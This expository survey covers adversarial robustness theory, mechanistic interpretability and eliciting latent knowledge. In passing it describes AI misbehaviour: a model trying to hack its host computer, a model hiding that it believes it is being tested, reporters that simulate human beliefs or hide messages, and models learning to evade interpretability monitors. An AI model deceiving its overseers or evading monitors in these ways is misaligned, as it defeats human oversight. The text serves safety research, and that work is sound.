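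Human vision seems to show that accurate, robust classifiers can exist, and ordinary training routinely produces accurate ones, but this doesn't guarantee that training can produce a robust one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a counterexample to that inference, which it calls "tempting". Every input has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule determines the label from the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature also gives the label. A classifier that relies on the tiny feature is always right until an attacker sets that feature to zero. A robust classifier has to know the arbitrary rule, and each example reveals the rule's output for only one combination of large features.

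Twenty-two large features have about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable:

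- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data is sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Two theoretical papers from that year made the case for data and for computation.

### The cost in examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a simple task. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The classes are bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length about √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). An attacker may shift each coordinate by up to ε.

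One example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. The learner uses the example as its estimate of θ and sorts new points by which side of the origin they fall on. The estimate is poor in any single coordinate, but the errors largely cancel across all d coordinates. A constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robust error of at most 1%, provided ε is no larger than 1/4 and not extremely small. That many are also nearly necessary, because with noise at the top of the allowed range and fewer than ε²√d / log d examples (up to a constant), every algorithm has an average robust error close to one half.

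The lower bound holds however much computing power the learner has. When there are few examples, every entry in the best estimate of θ is within the attacker's limit ε. The attacker can therefore shift the points in each class towards the other class by exactly that estimate, which leaves the learner with no information that distinguishes the two classes.

Schmidt and colleagues also found a case where robustness needs no extra examples. If every coordinate is originally +1 or −1, the classifier can round each one back to the nearer value, which undoes any shift smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. Rounding also helped real networks on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. On CIFAR-10, a network resisted attacks on all its training images, so it could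 represent robust answers for them, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%.

Other researchers soon reduced the number of labels needed. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) showed that, in the same Gaussian task, a learner can train a rough classifier on its labelled examples, use it to label many more, and train again on the result. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that a single labelled example is enough if there are sufficiently many unlabelled ones.

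A 2026 result seems at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. If some classifier in a class H makes no robust errors, then on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough. Here ε and δ are the error rate and chance of failure from Valiant's theorem, and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. But this compares worst cases over all data distributions. Schmidt and colleagues chose one distribution on which ordinary learning is unusually cheap, so both results can hold.

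The proof also doesn't establish that the computation can be done efficiently. In its basic form, the method trains a robust classifier on every subset of the m examples, 2^m in all, and takes a majority vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), which improved on an earlier bound that was exponential in the VC dimension, aims to reduce the computational problem to minimising robust error on the training set, but that step can itself require a lot of computation. The classifier produced by the vote need not belong to H. This matters because, as Hanneke and Shaeiri recount, an earlier proof showed that for some classes, no learner that must return a member of the class can succeed, even though the class contains a robust classifier.

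### The cost in computation

Bubeck and colleagues argued in 2018 that data was probably not the main obstacle. Suppose every version of a task has a robust classifier, and a finite list of classifiers covers all the versions. Then, much as in Valiant's theorem, relatively few examples are enough to choose from the list, but testing every classifier on it can take exponentially long.

They then built a task where a broad range of methods cannot avoid the long search. The inputs are points in d dimensions, nearly all within a distance of order √d of the origin. In most directions, both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution. In a few secret directions, the classes are well separated, but their averages, spreads and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. A measurement that averages over the data therefore reveals almost nothing unless it happens to align with the secret directions.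 One additional coordinate identifies the class, because it is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other.

A standard method can find an ordinary classifier that uses that coordinate, and it runs in polynomial time. But an attacker who can move points by more than ρ can erase the coordinate. A classifier that uses the secret directions would withstand much larger changes, and on the order of d examples contain enough information to find one. However, any statistical query method needs exponentially many queries in a power of d, even if each answer is accurate to an exponentially small error. Statistical query methods include logistic regression and gradient descent as it is usually analysed. They exclude methods such as nearest neighbour, which compares a new input with individual stored examples, though Bubeck and colleagues believed their task would be hard for those as well.

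Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction on methods with a standard cryptographic assumption. If that assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn the paper's new task robustly, even though a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

### Whether natural images are easier

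These tasks are artificial, and robust training may be easier on natural data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, the distances were more than twice the usual attack limit, so a robust classifier exists for these images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that training might avoid their own bound if real images contain less noise than their model assumes, or if a network's design already builds in some knowledge of what images look like. Bubeck and colleagues called whether natural distributions are also hard the most important open question for their thesis.

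The distances are again evidence that a robust classifier exists, but the general guarantee of learning one requires a very large number of examples. Prach and Lampert prove that if some classifier tolerates a change of δ in every coordinate, then nearest neighbour reaches 99% robust accuracy against changes half as large, given 37⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the number of coordinates. For δ = 0.1 and only ten coordinates, this is 370 billion. Their experiments suggest that real images are much easier than this but still have a milder form of the problem. More training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found directions in which the images vary so little that a small attack can erase the variation, yet classifiers can still use these directions to reach good ordinary accuracy. These directions correspond to the tiny feature in their counterexample.

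Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. Under the standard attack, which may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the best robust accuracy rose from 47% in 2018 to 71% by early 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then reached 74% with a model trained on 300 million synthetic images, using over 10^21 arithmetic operations. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reported 75.3% for the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, but in both rankings the leading model dates from 2024.

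Training for robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The model that Bunzel puts first classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without such training. Across the leaderboard, robust CIFAR-10 models average 7.6 percentage points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, 30 robust models average 46.7% accuracy against changes half the size of those used on CIFAR-10.

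Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance by enlarging the models and datasets would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips of the time. They put human performance at about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels, so part of the models' apparent shortfall is a fault in the test. The compute estimate is extrapolated from existing methods, and a better algorithm could need far less compute, as elimination does for noiseless parity. The estimate is good evidence against relying on scale alone, but weak evidence that the problem is intractable.

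Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural images of one class vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060. These images fill so much of the space that almost any picture is close to some of them. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied in fewer ways were more robust, though even the best remained far from the figure of about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues treat the problem as a warm-up for alignment, where good behaviour has to hold over an enormous space of images and text. Image researchers had an exact definition of the changes an attacker could make and could train against it, but developers of language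 models have no such definition for the ways a user might reword a request.

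## Fully explaining what a network computes

Developers cannot test a language model on every request a user might make, but they can read and change every weight and activation in its network (an activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input). The possibility argument is that, with this access, someone could in principle write out the network's algorithm in terms people understand. Developers could then work out how the network would handle an unusual request before anyone sends it.

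Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a complicated program's machine code back into readable source code. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) quotes their hope that, "if this were possible", it might explain current safety problems and even anticipate those of models not yet built.

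Full access to a network's weights guarantees that a complete description exists, because the list of weights is one. But nobody can follow a list of billions of numbers. A useful description would have to be far shorter and still faithful, and access alone doesn't establish that one exists or provide a way to find it.

### Splitting activations into features

Researchers began with single neurons, hoping that each one stood for one concept. Many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept, or feature, as a pattern across several neurons.

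Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blog survey of the field, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Using pairs allows many more concepts than using one neuron for each, since 512 neurons make 130,816 pairs. But if neurons are either on or off, a text about a cat and a chair turns on all three neurons, and so does a text about a cat and bread. The code works only if few features are active at once.

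A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that uses this property to recover the features:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each position in the text gives a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f = max(0, Wx + b), with one entry per candidate feature.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original as x̂ = Df + c, so each feature adds a fixed pattern of activations.
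4. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ small. The first term penalises lost information, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero.
5. People, or another AI, look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In 2023, researchers used the method to find readable features in a language model with 512 neurons, including one that seemed to represent God. Once researchers have named the features, they look for circuits, the parts of a network that work together to do a particular job.

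### What the features leave out

The reconstruction x̂ is never exact, and one way to measure the error is to replace x with x̂ in the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually makes the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate covers one autoencoder at one layer, and studying circuits of features requires several. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but said that converting prediction errors into computing power is difficult, so the figure is rough.

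Feature names also proved less reliable than they looked. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature named "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Even an accurate name can mislead researchers about what a feature does. When Anthropic investigated why its model Claude Mythos sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, it found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping it avoid risky actions.

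In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoder features for practical tasks. Astral Codex Ten describes a wider pattern in which features generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. One simple method is the linear probe, which averages a model's activations over examples of a concept and checks whether new activations point in a similar direction. By December 2025 the team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks, test problems that stand in for the real ones.

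Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders in its safety work, although its *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. If 50 features are active at each position, a reply 1,000 positions long gives 50,000 feature activations to interpret. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme averaged the network's activations over each reply before training the autoencoder, which would cut the 50,000 to about 50.

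In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the reply 77% of the time. But the judge picked the matching reply out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones, which often record specific phrases.

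### Which circuits are hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how much of the difficulty comes from the search itself. They treat a circuit as a set of neurons in a simple layered network. A circuit is sufficient for an input if switching off all the other neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. A sufficient circuit always exists, because the whole network is one, but only a small circuit would explain anything.

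Trying every set of neurons is as hopeless as trying every set of bits was for parity, and here a hardness result makes a shortcut like elimination unlikely. Finding a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons for a single input x is NP-complete. For a circuit C that matches the network M on every input, the question becomes

∃C ∀x C(x) = M(x), with at most u neurons in C

and this is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that theorists expect to be harder. Someone who proposes a circuit for one input can check it by running it once. Someone who proposes a circuit for all inputs has to rule out a disagreement on any of them, and a network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10^30.

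| What the researcher wants | For known inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Open |
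| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not another | Polynomial time | Open |

The difficulty remains even when the circuit is small and the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that no algorithm has a running time that explodes only with the size of the circuit and the depth of the network and grows slowly with the number of neurons. They also rule out several kinds of approximation, such as always coming within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit.

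The easy cases require less than a full explanation. A researcher can find neurons that respond to pictures of cats but not dogs by running the pictures through the network and reading the activations. A sufficient circuit with one essential neuron is also quick to find. The researcher switches neurons off one at a time until the output changes, then switches the last one back on. The neurons still on reproduce the output, and the last one is essential, although many of the others may be superfluous. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs, provided that switching them all off changes the output.

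A widely cited automated method from Conmy and colleagues (2023) works in much the same way. It goes through the components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains the method's mixed record: it runs in polynomial time, so it can find circuits that work on the tested inputs, but it is unlikely to find the smallest ones or ones that stay faithful on other inputs.

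These are worst-case results, and trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The NP-complete problems may still be manageable in practice, because researchers can translate them into logic problems for which good solvers exist. They can't do this for the problem of finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input, which is the version closest to what a safety team wants.

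### Proofs as a test of understanding

An explanation can sound right and still leave out something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. They had to assume the worst possible behavior from any part of the model that an explanation did not cover. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof of a lower bound close to the true accuracy.

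Researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The models' algorithm is simple to describe. Each model gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 40 gets about 53% of the weight when the other three numbers are all 39.

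A proof here is a calculation on the model's weights, together with an argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The researchers tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
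| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first strategy requires no understanding of the model, but each number added to the input multiplies the computation required by more than 64. The second relies on the fact that this kind of model is right on a longer list if it is right on every three-number input built from the numbers in that list. The third also uses the fact that the model gives very little weight to numbers well below the largest, so the proof can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs left less of the model's behaviour unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, those whose explanation fitted the model more closely proved higher accuracy.

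The main obstacle was noise, even for a one-layer model on a task that a programmer could write in one line of code. The model calculates its weighting by multiplying four matrices, and a very simple pattern approximates their product well. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing. Ten thousand independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 100, but to 10,000 in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, in which case a network could behave reliably without there being a short proof that it does. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, an approach that other researchers apply to rare failures.

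### Translating activations into text

Researchers have had more practical success by training AI systems to describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One learned to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learned to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded the pair when the rebuilt activation was close to the original.

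Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents with access to the descriptions outperformed the baselines.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could converge on wording that rebuilds the activation well but misleads a human reader. Astral Codex Ten points out that the interpreter in such tools is itself a network that nobody understands, that it tends to guess when it lacks information, and that it may not be trustworthy if it is a copy of the suspect model. Developers who train a model until the interpreter stops flagging problems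 may only teach the model to represent its misbehavior in ways the interpreter cannot read.

The Jacobian lens, a tool that takes less compute, calculates how small changes to a model's activations would affect its later words, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably identifies the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

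Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 it announced that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's activity into text was proving tractable and was already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

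Difficulty was only part of the reason for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on reading their output. Anthropic also needed to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. The change is therefore good evidence that full explanation will not be achieved soon enough for the models Anthropic is releasing now, but weaker evidence that it is unachievable.

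### The case for continuing

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks. The most optimistic recent case for the work is Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and gave up on single neurons too soon.

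Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and flaws in the model's architecture. Later, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks should mix more unrelated concepts in each neuron, but their neurons instead covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

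The results for language models are preliminary. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive and negative outputs counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that appear to mix several ideas seem to represent a single idea that broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

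testingthewaters summarises a second Goodfire post, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at a time, a circuit may involve far fewer parts than the size of the network suggests. Cammarata also wants to test explanations with large numbers of AI agents, which would greatly reduce the human labour.

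If these findings hold up, they remove one reason for pessimism, since researchers would no longer need a lossy second network to get readable parts. But working out what a neuron responds to is the kind of question Adolfi and colleagues found easy. A full explanation also has to cover how the neurons combine. The searches for that are hard, and it is where Gross and colleagues' errors accumulated even in a one-layer model. A neuron's label also comes from the texts researchers have tried, so it may not hold for a request unlike any of them.

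## Getting a model to report what it knows

A safety team that can't explain a whole network might settle for honest answers to specific questions about what the network has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, usually shortened to ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but does not report. Their report described the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies alignment mainly through theory, and they hoped to make significant progress within a year.

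The possibility argument is that the information must be somewhere in the model. If a model correctly predicts what a camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, some part of the model's computation must reflect the tampering. So some program could presumably read that part and report the tampering.

### The diamond in the vault

In the ELK report's example, an AI operates a vault that holds a diamond. It searches through many sequences of actions, most of them too complicated for a person to follow. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence, and outputs the footage that would come next. The AI carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate best. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, scores as well as one that stops a thief.

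Extra cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues would rather find out from the predictor whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They add a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in cases they can't follow.

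At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks through the points for the diamond and reports where it is.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

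The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. If a fake replaces the diamond and nobody could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there.

### Why the translator's existence is not enough

Training scores a reporter by how well its answers match labels made by people watching footage. Where people judge correctly, both reporters get perfect scores, so the data doesn't favour the translator. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, the translator loses marks for 100 correct answers, while the simulator can reproduce every mistake and still get a perfect score.

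In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of both points. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it does as well as possible on the training objective however the environment shifts. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided nothing in the method favours one capable agent over another.

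In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and all the labels are right. A model trained on them could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. It also doesn't rule out training that uses a model's internals as well as its behaviour, which Friedl and colleagues recommend trying.

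### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a case in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The case has to be possible but needn't be likely, because the researchers want a method that works however models turn out.

One builder's idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits a weakness in the camera software that the onlookers don't think of, so they see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates an onlooker gets this case wrong. A better simulator that checks every weakness a person could think of gets it right, but still fails when the AI exploits physics that no person knows.

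The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people that physics. The breaker objects that this may take too much computation. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training a system that can explain why they fold that way, and the same may be true of the vault. Christiano and colleagues want an honest reporter that adds only slightly to the computation the predictor needs, since developers could otherwise build the predictor alone. Searching directly for the most accurate model of the world that people could use may not help either, because that model might have no component that corresponds to a diamond.

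### Why the translator may be more complex

If both reporters fit the labels, training could still favour the translator by penalising some feature of the simulator, and complexity looks like a good candidate. The simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the footage, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

But the translator's size can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends on the human model, which stays the same as AI improves. A predictor that represents solid objects needs a short translation, but one that represents molecules, atoms or physical fields may need a much longer one. Suppose the simulator takes 10^9 units and the translator takes one unit for every thousand variables in the predictor. With 10^11 variables, the translator is a tenth the size of the simulator. With 10^13, it is ten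 times the size, and the penalty now selects the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator must work through the human model. The penalty works only if the training questions make that step require a lot of computation, and it isn't clear that they would. Neither reporter could answer some hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says.

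Another approach is to penalise the reporter for using information from late in the predictor's computation. The predictor must compute where the diamond is before it can produce the footage that the simulator needs, so the penalty is meant to fall on the simulator. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible will therefore say that the diamond is safe, even if the thief goes on to steal it.

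Real translators could be simpler than these cases suggest, because language models learn from human writing and may end up with roughly human concepts. One alignment researcher found this argument persuasive but later doubted it, reasoning that the most accurate possible predictor would simulate individual air molecules. Models' concepts might become more human as the models improve and then less so, and nobody knows how human the concepts of dangerous models would be. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues already thought it plausible that translation would be complex for existing networks.

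### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it seemed to survive every counterexample that ARC had published so far. ARC then grouped the proposals, including the winners, by the counterexamples that still defeated them:

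| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers vary when the predictor's state varies but the footage doesn't | The reporter uses the state as a random seed and describes any world that fits the footage |
| Penalise a reporter that another model could adapt to predict human beliefs | A simulator with scrambled code, which no one can easily adapt |
| Reward a reporter whose answers help another AI | The reporter hides messages in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
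| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | The predictor stores sentences, and adding the word "not" is a tiny change to its state |
| Penalise a reporter for reading much of the predictor's state | Less of the state may be enough to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the state so that it answers questions but can't recreate the footage | The compressor simulates human beliefs and stores only those |
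| Change the predictor's state to alter one answer, and check that the others stay plausible | The reporter looks for a sign of interference and then simulates a person answering the hypothetical question |
| Train reporters for a series of slightly better predictors | The predictor acquires a second way of predicting, and adding a simulator for it is easier than a second translator |

The contest did not show that ELK is impossible. Each counterexample is itself an existence claim, since it describes a possible world in which a method fails. ARC admits that several of them make extra pessimistic assumptions. The compression counterexample in its simplest form would have to enumerate every possible world, and ARC isn't sure that any feasible version exists. So a dishonest reporter, like an honest one, can exist in principle and still take too much computation for training to find. The stronger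 evidence of difficulty is that most of the 197 proposals were in areas ARC had already explored.

### Bounding the cost of a translation

If the correct translation can take any amount of computation, no tractable method can solve ELK. Soon after the contest, a forum post concluded that a solution needs an argument that the translation can't take too much computation. The post considered three meanings of "know", starting with the one that requires the most computation.

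In the broadest sense of "know", the predictor knows everything that anyone could infer from its state. If it represents the positions of a row of dominoes, it counts as knowing how they will fall, even if it never computed this. An honest reporter would then have to do more reasoning than the predictor.

A narrower sense counts only what a program could extract at limited cost. Someone who owns a manual for a very fast sorting method can use the method when the need arises, but someone who owns an encrypted copy can't. The post defines "L-knowledge" of a yes-or-no fact with a program that reads a full record of the predictor's computation and outputs two bits. One bit says whether the program can settle the fact in this case, and the other gives the answer. If the program is K bits long and runs for T steps, the predictor has L-knowledge of the fact when the program can settle it and

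K + log T < L

The program must also be right in every case where it gives an answer. A single program has to cover many cases, because otherwise the definition would be trivial. For any one yes-or-no question, either a very short program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right.

The limit restricts a program's length much more tightly than its running time. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time adds only 1 to the total. A 900-bit program that runs for 2^100 steps has a total of 1,000, so it would count as knowledge for any L above 1,000, even though no computer could finish running it.

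K + log T is also the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps in a brute-force search. There are 2^K programs of K bits, and running each for T steps takes 2^K × T steps, which equals 2^(K + log T). Like the search through Valiant's hypotheses, this is feasible when K + log T is 50 and hopeless when it is 100. A program that translates the internals of a large network into human concepts would almost certainly be much longer than 100 bits. Brute force also needs a test to identify the right program, and the human simulator passes the obvious tests. According to the post itself, a translation might take little compute to run and still be intractable to find.

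In the narrowest sense, the predictor must also know that it knows. Suppose someone believes that water consists of tiny demons, but their predictions all match ordinary chemistry. A program could extract the chemistry, though the person would sincerely deny that it was true. The post argues that deceiving someone requires this narrowest kind of knowledge, so a method that extracts only this kind might still prevent deception. This narrow sense might also limit the effort needed to find the translation, but the post does not formally define it.

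Christiano replied that ELK need not be intractable. He would say that a model knows a fact only when it uses the fact to make better predictions. The translator may then be enormous, but he doubted that it could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. It should be at most about as large as the relevant part of the predictor, plus a term for the human model. Training both together might therefore take little more compute than training the predictor alone.

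This answers the worry that the translator would be impractically large, but it doesn't ensure that training produces the translator rather than the simulator. A penalty on size favors the smaller of the two, and a translator no larger than its predictor can still be much larger than a simulator.

### Flagging unusual reasons

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a way to avoid translation. Researchers start with many cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. They look for an explanation of why the predictor expects to see the diamond in those cases, which is roughly that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor expects to see the diamond in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies.

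Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video. The footage looks the same as before, but now it does so because someone made the copy to match, so the detector should raise an alarm. The method doesn't require anyone to find the part of the network that represents "diamond". ARC hoped it would also catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and later turns on its developers, because different reasoning would produce the two kinds of behaviour.

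The plan needs a definition of "explanation", a way to check whether a new case falls under one, and a way to find explanations. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), identifies finding explanations as the step most likely to make the plan fail, because there is "no simple intuitive story" for why it should be tractable. ARC had earlier written that there was a good chance it would not be possible at all.

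### Primes and numbers that pass for primes

The plan also assumes that when two mechanisms can produce the same prediction, an efficient program can identify which one did. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano examines this assumption with an example from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. This takes little time even for very large n. A prime always passes, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, if n = 15 and a = 2, then 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2, so 15 is not prime.

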